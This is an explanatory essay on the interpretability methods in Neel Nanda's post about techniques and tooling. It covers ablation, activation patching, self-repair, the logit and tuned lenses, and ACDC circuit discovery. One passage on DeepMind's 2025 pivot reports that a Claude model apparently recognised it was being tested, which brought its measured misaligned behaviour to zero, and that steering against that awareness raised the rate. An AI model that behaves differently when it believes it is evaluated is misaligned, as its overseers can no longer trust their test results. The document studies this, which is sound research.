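# Techniques, Tooling and Automation in Neel Nanda's 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability

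## What the post asked for and why

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. Training produces a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and researchers study them roughly as an engineer might study a compiled program without its source code. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that, to a first approximation, the field is about the finished network and not about how training shaped it.

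Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a sequence of posts from late 2022 and early 2023 that gives newcomers specific problems to work on. Most of the posts cover one kind of model or question, such as toy language models, circuits in real language models, training dynamics, image models or reinforcement learning. The January 2023 post on techniques, tooling and automation is about the methods themselves. It is the seventh post in the sequence and the sixth to list problems, so its 59 problems are numbered 6.1 to 6.59.

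Nanda complained that the field had no established toolkit or agreed standard of evidence, so each paper used its own somewhat improvised methods. Researchers were searching for circuits, which are subgraphs of a model's components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour. The number of possible circuits is enormous, and researchers who find a candidate still have to show that the model really works that way. Nanda wanted to know when the existing methods give misleading results and what would count as having understood a circuit. He also wanted new methods, better shared software, and automation of work that researchers were doing by hand.

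### Inside a transformer

A language model such as GPT-2 is a transformer. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, called its attention pattern, and copies a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP then processes each position separately, and researchers usually call its units the model's neurons.

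Heads and MLP layers add to the vector at a position; they don't overwrite it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and every later component reads from it. After the last layer the stream at the final position is

$x = e + \sum_h a_h + \sum_l m_l$

where $e$ is the starting vector for that position, $a_h$ the output of head $h$ and $m_l$ the output of MLP layer $l$. The model rescales $x$, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the logit difference between a right answer and a chosen wrong one measures how strongly the model prefers the first to the second.

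Since $x$ is a sum, a researcher can hold the rescaling fixed and multiply a single term by the final matrix to see how far one component pushes a given token's score up or down. This technique, called direct logit attribution, takes little compute and works on any circuit, and Nanda wants people to find out where it fails.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Many of Nanda's examples come from one small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store ...", the model should answer "John". In 2022 Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. The circuit follows a simple procedure in which it finds the names, detects which one has appeared twice, and outputs the other.

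Some heads detect, at the second "Mary", that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here Mary) carry that information to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "Mary". Name mover heads, which attend to names and copy them, therefore attend mostly to "John" and raise its logit. Negative name mover heads also attend to "John" but lower its logit, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes.

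Backup name movers contribute little until the main name movers are disabled, and then they take over the copying. Nanda's post includes a graph of every head's direct effect on the logits before and after ablating one important name mover (ablation means removing a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with zero). The ablated head's effect drops to zero, and the effects of two other heads change greatly to compensate. Judging the ablated head only by how much the model's answer worsened would therefore underestimate its importance.

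### The problems

Each problem is rated from A to D for difficulty. A newcomer could attempt an A problem, B and C problems need more experience and time, and D problems are the hardest and most open-ended. An asterisk marks the problems Nanda was especially keen on.

| Problems | Subject | What the post asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1–6.10 | Breaking current techniques | Cases, in real or toy models, where a standard method misleads |
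| 6.11–6.13 | Composition between heads | Automatic ways to tell which earlier heads feed which later ones |
| 6.14–6.17 | Patching comparisons | Tests of whether different ways of corrupting a prompt agree, and of patching single layers or neurons |
| 6.18–6.27 | Head and neuron detectors | Scores for how well each component fits a known role, and a "wiki" of the results |
| 6.28–6.38 | Maximum activating examples | Better use of the texts on which a neuron responds most strongly, and an equivalent for heads |
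| 6.39–6.41 | Using language models | GPT-3 as a reader of those texts, or as a writer of matched prompts |
| 6.42–6.45 | Borrowing from other interpretability work | Trials of outside methods on circuits that people already understand |
| 6.46–6.47 | Testing and finding circuits | A number for how real a circuit is, and an automatic search for new ones |
| 6.48 | TransformerLens | Fixes and features for Nanda's software library |
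| 6.49–6.58 | Model diffing | Tools that find what differs between two models |
| 6.59 | Rotary attention | A way to analyse heads whose attention rule changes with the distance between tokens |

Only two problems have a plain D. One is to find any useful way to use a language model in interpretability work (6.41), a topic on which Nanda admitted he had no great ideas. The other is to adapt to text an automated system that looks for bugs in image classifiers by generating synthetic pictures (6.45). Four of the eight problems with a plain A are to build a detector for a single type of attention head.

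In the first group of problems, Nanda suggests GPT-Neo Small as a starting point for work on direct logit attribution. The logit lens, a forerunner of the method, seems to work badly on that model unless the final layer is counted as part of the decoding step. He also lists ways direct logit attribution might fail in principle. A component can matter by lowering the logits of wrong answers, which raises the right answer's probability without changing its logit. It can also matter by changing the scale factor in the layer normalisation, which direct logit attribution treats as fixed. Nanda is similarly suspicious of composition scores, which are meant to measure from the weights alone how strongly two heads interact, because anecdotally they didn't work on the IOI circuit.

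Detectors look easier, at least for the best-known case. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. To find such heads, a researcher gives the model a string of random tokens repeated twice and measures how much each head attends, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. The repetition is the only pattern in the text, so a head is unlikely to score high by accident. Nanda had already run the same code for this on 40 models.

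### Four ways in which methods differ

Before listing the problems, the post sorts interpretability methods along four spectrums. One runs from general to specific. Direct logit attribution is general because it applies even to circuits nobody has discovered yet, whereas the induction head test finds only one kind of head. Nanda prefers general methods, other things being equal, but specific ones are much easier to make.

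Techniques can also be exploratory or confirmatory. A researcher who is confused about a model wants plenty of data to look at, such as plots of attention patterns or of the main directions along which activations vary. Once there is a hypothesis, the researcher tries to disprove it, and the method should then produce a result that other people can trust, ideally a number, rather than a picture that has to be read subjectively. Nanda's favourite candidate was Redwood's causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and checks how much of the model's performance remains.

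The spectrum from rigorous to suggestive describes how much a result proves. Nanda's rigorous example is activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If copying a single activation flips the answer, that activation very probably held the information that distinguishes the prompts. His suggestive example is reading a neuron's maximum activating examples, the texts that activate it most strongly. A neuron whose top texts all concern one subject may respond to different things at moderate strength. Problem 6.37 asks people to find neurons that seem to have a single meaning on computer code or web text alone, but not when both are examined. Still, top texts that have nothing in common are good evidence that a neuron has several meanings.

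The post's most useful advice may be to keep track of which methods fail together. Activation patching and ablation may well go wrong in the same situations, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A result can also be informative in only one direction. If removing a component ruins the behaviour, that is decent evidence that it matters, but if the behaviour survives, a backup head may have compensated for the loss.

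Lastly, methods range from scalable ones, which run on any model and return a simple output, to labour-intensive ones, the most extreme of which is inspecting weights by hand. Much of the post's argument is about how soon to move from scalable methods to labour-intensive ones.

### The argument for waiting

That argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Claims about what happens inside a network deserve scepticism. Claims that a method works in general, or without human judgement, deserve more of it.
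2. To earn trust, a method should first run on circuits that people already understand, where they can see what it gets right and what it misses.
3. Real language models offered only about three well-understood circuits.
4. So it is plausible that the field shouldn't focus too hard on automation or scale until it has at least twenty, and diverse ones.

Nanda called automation the "holy grail", and thought the most realistic way to understand superhuman systems was to hand over more and more of the work to weaker systems, while making sure that the weaker systems were aligned and that people understood them. In the meantime, he proposed a loop: use known circuits to develop scalable methods, use those methods to find new circuits, study the new circuits thoroughly by hand, and check whether the methods were right. He worried that newcomers would skip the slow work by hand and produce techniques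 that don't really work. He was equally against discarding a promising approach merely for fear that it would never scale.

The problems mostly follow this order. A new way of finding revealing examples for attention heads should be tested first on induction heads and then on the IOI circuit. A tool for comparing models, given a one-layer and a two-layer model, should find that induction heads are the main difference, because they need two heads in different layers and so can't exist in the smaller model.

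I think the second premise is where the trouble lies. 

A circuit counts as well understood because of evidence from earlier methods, such as ablation and patching. A new method that recovers the IOI circuit may therefore share their blind spots. Nanda partly concedes this in problem 6.46, which asks for ways of showing that a familiar circuit is real "or trying to disprove" it. He also offers the figure of twenty as a hunch, without deriving it.

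### The change of aim in December 2025

Over the next few years, researchers began listing open problems together. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, reviewed the field's frontier and priorities in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). By then Nanda was losing faith in the larger goal. Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with him, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

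In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind formally gave up the aim of near-complete reverse engineering and chose proxy tasks instead. A proxy task is an objective task on today's models that gives measurable feedback and tracks progress towards a larger goal, which for this team is helping advanced AI go well. It needn't be a narrow benchmark. In one example, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to extract it. Another is to predict what an intervention will do and then check the prediction.

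Part of the reasoning was that models now showed behaviour worth studying for its own sake, and most existing methods struggled with it because it involved large models, long chains of reasoning and complicated environments. Google DeepMind's leading example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The direction might itself carry something related to misalignment, which Google DeepMind doubts but calls an important possibility to check.

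The other part was disappointment, above all with sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features, in the hope that every feature has a readable meaning. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately these combinations could reconstruct the activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score implied. The team learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on the features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

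The 2025 "pivot" kept more of the 2023 post's reasoning than the word suggests. Both posts start from the worry that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves, and both conclude that methods need to be tested against something external. The test was a set of well-understood circuits in 2023 and success at a task in 2025, when whether the field had reached twenty circuits was no longer a consideration. By then the team also thought GPT-2 Small, where the IOI circuit was found, was so far from frontier models that findings there might be quirks, and held projects on it to a higher standard.

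Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that choosing work by its theory of change, by comparative advantage and by whether it will prove useful within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have forecast what their theories would be good for. He also criticised AI safety research more widely for aiming at marginal gains. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from work of that kind. Ngo later restated his complaint as a shortage of science-type approaches relative to engineering-type ones. Shah maintained his view and pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

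The team anticipated the objection in the post and conceded that undirected exploration might produce the largest breakthroughs. But they expect that researchers do too much curiosity-driven work relative to its value because they enjoy it. They therefore argue that the next researcher choosing what to work on should favor more directed work, while some of the field continues to explore. This argument is reasonable if the field does too much exploration, but the team admits that this is hard to tell.

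David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, argued for curiosity at a workshop that same month. Bau (2025) recalls in *In Defense of Curiosity* that Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo had already worked for years on the great questions of astronomy, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The revision is closer to the position of the DeepMind team, which allows exploration if it starts somewhere promising and ends with a test. Bau and the team still disagree about how soon the test should come, with the team aiming for two weeks.

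Leo Gao disputed the facts in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published within days of the DeepMind post, arguing that the attempt to understand networks fully was making plenty of progress towards circuits that were both simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. Google DeepMind had given specific reasons to doubt this. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away, and models that act over many steps and use outside tools had made the algorithms more complex. It also cited self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has removed, so causal interventions don't give clean information. In January 2023, self-repair had been a puzzle about a few backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

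## Where ablation and activation patching mislead

Ablating a component means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts. Random ablation, which most papers call resample ablation, uses the component's output on some other text.

Setting a head's output to zero can do damage unrelated to the behaviour under study, because the head may add much the same vector on every text and later layers can come to depend on that constant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the IOI circuit, got noisy results from zero ablation and used mean ablation instead. It replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average kept the information that a name was present but not which name had appeared twice.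 An average over ordinary IOI sentences would also have kept the information that a name was repeated, because every one of them repeats a name.

Ablating a component can have a large effect because the whole model depends on it. Nanda warns that ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small breaks the model generally, so a large effect from ablating that layer is not evidence that it has a role in any particular circuit.

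### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is more selective than ablation because the replacement values come from a carefully chosen prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations also encode that the text is English and that it states a fact about a place, and ablation can disturb any of this. Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

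For the IOI task the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store ...", and store every component's output.
2. Run a corrupted prompt in which John gives the milk, so that the right answer becomes "Mary".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's output with the stored clean value, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" in all three runs, then repeat for the next component.

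Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, expressed the effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$\text{effect} = \dfrac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −0.7 after patching one head. (These numbers are invented, although GPT-2 Small does average 3.56 on the task.) The effect is then (−0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.4, so this head's output alone restores 40% of the gap.

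Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run, while noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run. The noising score is the share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs that is lost. If the gap is 7 and noising a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.8, the score is 0.7 / 7, or 0.1. Denoising and noising scores can differ without either being wrong, because denoising tests whether a value is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

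Both results also depend on which pair of prompts is used. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject, their searches found at most one of the three name mover heads, but when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every version of the technique found all three. A component that treats both prompts alike will not show up, however important it is. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't reveal a component that only encodes that the answer should be a country.

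### AND and OR

Nanda's post warned that activation patching breaks when a behaviour depends on several variables, such as two components, and the researcher patches only one.

| What the output needs | Corrupt A alone (noising) | Restore A alone (denoising) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | The behaviour disappears | Nothing comes back |
| A OR B | Nothing changes | The behaviour comes back fully |

Restoring only A has no effect in the AND case because B is still corrupted, and corrupting only A has no effect in the OR case because B is still intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both components.

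Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the two words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. So successful denoising shows that a set of values at one point in the network is enough to produce the behaviour, but it can miss most of the circuit upstream.

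In an AND circuit, denoising one component may leave the output unchanged even though that component holds half of the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for people outside the field, overlooks this. It explains denoising with an example about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

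### Self-repair

Backup heads are an example of the OR case in a real model. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search and selected eight heads that had taken over. Four closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the subject. Noising therefore understates the importance of the main name movers, just as ablation does.

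Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which might encourage the network to develop backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

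"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. Direct logit attribution gave the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect was how far that logit moved when the researchers ablated the layer and let the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also break later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large. In the paper's worked examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation. Late MLP layers had been pushing the preferred answer's logit down, and they pushed less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored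 about 70% of the lost logits.

Reduced suppression also contributes to self-repair on the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair after ablating the three name mover heads to the two negative name mover heads. These heads suppress what earlier heads promote, so they have less to suppress after the ablation. The backup heads compensate by a different mechanism.

Facts and IOI sentences are narrow samples of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on text like that used in training, and defined

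$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and replacing its output with an unrelated one lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was incomplete on average and very noisy across tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect came from the final layer normalisation rather than spare heads. The normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. This rescaling accounted for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which Rushing and Nanda treated as a rough indication. It occurred even for heads with no attention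 or MLP layer after them.

The three kinds of ablation differ in how often they trigger this rescaling, which is relevant to problem 6.8, on finding cases where one method breaks and another doesn't. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, zero ablation triggered the rescaling every time, mean ablation on 98.75% of tokens and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda advised either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the scale factor while ablating.

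Some of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons, which varied between prompts. Rushing and Nanda also speculated that many components each act to improve the current guess, so if earlier components leave a task unfinished, the next head able to do it does. Consistent with this, the backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text without any ablation. Anecdotally, however, other components didn't seem to compensate for ablated induction heads.

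Rushing and Nanda were not very worried about how this affects circuit-finding, since a researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs to the circuit, and an important one usually remains visible after losing part of its score. That is reasonable for the average case but less reassuring for the IOI task, where removing every main name mover lowered performance by only 5%. The IOI result matters because researchers look for circuits on narrow tasks like that one.

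### Holding the backups still

McGrath and colleagues suggested borrowing from the study of actual causality, which asks what caused a particular event. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) take up the idea in *Slaying the Hydra*, published in October. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as the cause.

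In a language model, the researcher corrupts a set of components $M$ in the clean run and pins some later components $W$, the "witnesses", to their clean values:

$\text{effect} = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD(M \text{ corrupted},\ W \text{ pinned clean})$

A pinned backup head can't respond to the loss of the main head. Researchers usually don't know in advance which components are backups, so the method averages over many random choices of which components to pin, called witnesses.

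Using witnesses reversed the ranking on the IOI circuit. Under ordinary noising, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the main ones 0.14, which made the backups look more important. With witnesses, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Larger models have too many combinations of components to test them all, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, a program that learns which heads to corrupt together. It starts with large groups of heads and narrows them down. A main head and its backup can land in the same group, and corrupting both at once reveals an OR relation even without pinning anything.

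The experiments used GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition and subject–verb agreement. One score measured how much of a task's performance corrupting the chosen heads removed. Another subtracted the average damage to other tasks. Both gave extra weight to small sets of heads.

| Method | Mean loss on the task | Mean loss after subtracting damage elsewhere |
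|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 |

JuntaLearner improves only slightly on ordinary noising unless its settings are tuned, and the tuned results come from the best settings found in a search over these same scores. Its clearer advantage is speed on the largest model. On Llama's slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head took 97. On the two smaller models, it was slower than ordinary patching.

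Pinning, the part of the method that corrected the IOI ranking, did not generally help. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the score that accounts for damage elsewhere but worsened the others. The single setting chosen for each of the three models pins nothing. This may be because the final tests leave backups free to act, so a list of heads that disables a behaviour has to include them, whereas pinning is designed to show which heads produced the behaviour in the undisturbed run. A low noising score doesn't show whether a head belongs on that list or whether it contributed to the undisturbed run.

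### Random noise or a matched prompt

Problem 6.14 is about whether it matters how a researcher corrupts the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, with three times the embeddings' usual standard deviation, and then restored clean values at one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. The MLP layers appeared to be responsible, but Meng and colleagues tested them by restoring about ten neighbouring layers together.

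Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 matched pairs of facts. Noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLP layers around layer 16. Across window sizes, this peak was two to five times as high as the one produced by matched prompts, such as a prompt with the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. They didn't conclude that the original peak was an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks the matched prompts gave the sharper result.

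In the IOI circuit, the name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. With a matched prompt they behave normally and attend to the other name, but with noise they split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, brought back the full logit difference after a matched corruption but only about half of it after noise. The noise apparently removed the information about the subject and also disrupted the mechanism that would have used it. This evidence is tentative because it comes only from denoising and from models of at most 6 billion parameters, but it is a good reason to prefer matched prompts where they exist.

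The metric can also hide components. After a matched corruption, the probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03. For that reason, one of the two negative name movers fell below Zhang and Nanda's threshold, while the logit difference detected both. Heimersheim and Nanda also preferred the logit difference, but warned that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like a recovery, because a corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer and the damage can lower that answer's logit. They advised checking the two logits separately.

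Problem 6.15 is about what happens to the ten-layer result when single layers are patched instead. Zhang and Nanda found that patching single MLP layers gave only a weak peak, much less sharp than the ten-layer one. They also compared patching a whole window at once with summing the effects of patching each of its layers separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint patch gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Restoring a whole window can block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between restored layers, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole and can't be attributed to a particular layer within it.

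Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had mostly stopped using the noise method, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still applies it, to models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The paper uses the same noise level, windows of layers and a score based on probability. It uses windows because restoring a single layer has little effect, the case in which Zhang and Nanda allowed them. Its use of noise and probability goes against their advice.

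### Reading the answer off the residual stream

Direct logit attribution doesn't require interventions, but self-repair still affects it. A layer can add a lot to the correct answer's logit, but a later MLP layer can cancel most of that contribution before it reaches the output. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found also supports Nanda's suspicion of the fixed scale factor.

Scores computed from a head's weights have a different limitation. Problem 6.10 concerns a score that estimates whether a head tends to copy the tokens it attends to. Wang and colleagues used a related test, feeding names through a head's weights as if it attended to them perfectly, and the name movers passed on more than 95% of names. A test like this measures what a head would write if it attended to a name, but not whether it does attend to it.

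The logit lens applies the idea of direct logit attribution to the whole residual stream. It takes the stream after some middle layer, $h$, and decodes it as though the model had finished:

$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}(h)\,W_U$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. In effect this is zero ablation of every later layer, and it inherits the weakness of zero ablation. If the later layers add something far from zero on average, the decoder receives an input unlike any it normally gets.

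This goes most visibly wrong with GPT-Neo. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the fix Nanda's post mentioned, keeping the final layer in the decoder, only partly worked for GPT-Neo models. When they gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version a passage, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The embeddings may be part of the cause. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* calculated that the model's token embeddings have an average length of 11.4 and that their mean has a length of 11, so nearly all of each vector is an offset that every token shares.

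The lens could mislead even when its output looked sensible. In the larger GPT-Neo, it systematically favoured some words over others, and at most layers its average predictions were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model were 0.0068 bits apart.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$

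The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers usually add, much as mean ablation uses a component's average output instead of zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ accounts for differences in how layers represent the same information. Training adjusts both to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one, while the model itself stays fixed. The resulting predictions were more accurate and much less biased. Directions in the stream that strongly influenced the lens also tended to influence the model, which is some evidence that the lens hadn't learned a separate way to reach the answer. The lens still decodes the whole stream, so it doesn't directly provide a corrected score for each component, which was the goal of problem 6.3.

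Later lenses can have the same problem. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, one version of a newer lens seemed to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses across all the prompts were just nine tokens, all generic filler. A few abnormally large dimensions in GPT-2's activations caused this.

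## Finding circuits automatically, from ACDC onward

Ablation and patching measure how important a component is, but a researcher still has to decide what to patch next. In Problem 6.47, Nanda asked readers to automate this search by building on Arthur Conmy's work on "recursive path patching". Conmy had begun that work at Redwood Research with Haoxing Du before Nanda's post appeared in January 2023, and by April 2023 it had become ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

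### Patching one connection

Activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component. Path patching replaces it for only one of them. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can swap head $A$'s term in the input that component $B$ reads and leave the rest alone:

$x_B' = x_B - a_A^{\text{clean}} + a_A^{\text{corrupted}}$

Everything else still receives $A$'s clean output, so any change in the answer must have passed through the connection, or edge, from $A$ to $B$.

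An attention head uses its input to compute queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. Path patching can target the queries, keys and values separately, so it is a natural approach to problems 6.11 to 6.13, on detecting which earlier heads feed which later ones. One method, from problem 6.12, is to split a head's query, key and value on a given prompt into the terms that each earlier head contributes, and look for large ones. But a large term doesn't always matter, because if it raises the attention score of every token equally, the attention pattern stays the same. Path patching, the subject of 6.13, measures the effect on the output directly.

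Conmy's *Automatic patching for discovering circuits* describes an early version of ACDC. It starts at the end of the prompt and patches each connection into the output. It keeps the connections whose effect exceeds a threshold, moves to the components at their other ends, and repeats. On the IOI task, with a threshold of a 7% change in logit difference, it found name movers, an S-inhibition head and a pair of heads that form an induction mechanism. In Conmy's example of a failure, five heads each add 1 to an output and the threshold is 2, so the search finds nothing even though the heads produce the whole output.

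### How ACDC works

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the usual way of finding a circuit into three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric for how well the model performs.
2. Choose the level of detail, such as whole heads and MLP layers or single neurons. This turns the model into a graph of components and edges.
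3. Patch repeatedly to remove as many components and edges as possible while preserving the behaviour.

ACDC automates only the third step. It runs the model on the clean prompts, but every edge it has removed carries the value from a corrupted prompt. It then compares the predictions with those of the full model by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\dfrac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$

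Here $P(t)$ is the full model's probability for token $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the removals. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, and it grows as $Q(t)$ becomes small for tokens where $P(t)$ is large.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each component, it removes incoming edges one at a time and recalculates the divergence after each removal. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise, it puts the edge back.

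Suppose $\tau$ is 0.010 and the divergence so far is 0.020. Removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.004, to 0.024, so ACDC leaves that edge out. Removing the next edge raises it by 0.036, to 0.060, so ACDC restores that edge and continues from 0.024.

The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. A hundred removals that each raise it by 0.004 would add 0.4 without any of them failing the test. Conmy's example of the five heads therefore remains a problem, because when many components each contribute a little to a behaviour, removing them one by one can eliminate it.

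The order in which ACDC tests edges matters when two of them are redundant. Suppose removing either $A$ or $B$ alone raises the divergence by 0.001, but removing both raises it by 0.5. ACDC discards whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the result shows one edge as essential and omits the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. Real models contain similar redundancy, as the self-repair in the IOI circuit shows.

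### What ACDC found and missed

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and favours two-digit endings above 17. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit other researchers had worked out by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them.

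Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods they adapted from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the top ones. They ran all three methods at many settings and compared the edges each selected with published circuits. They summarised each comparison as an area under a curve, which is 1 for a method that finds every edge of the published circuit and no others.

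| Task, and what the search preserved | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI, logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
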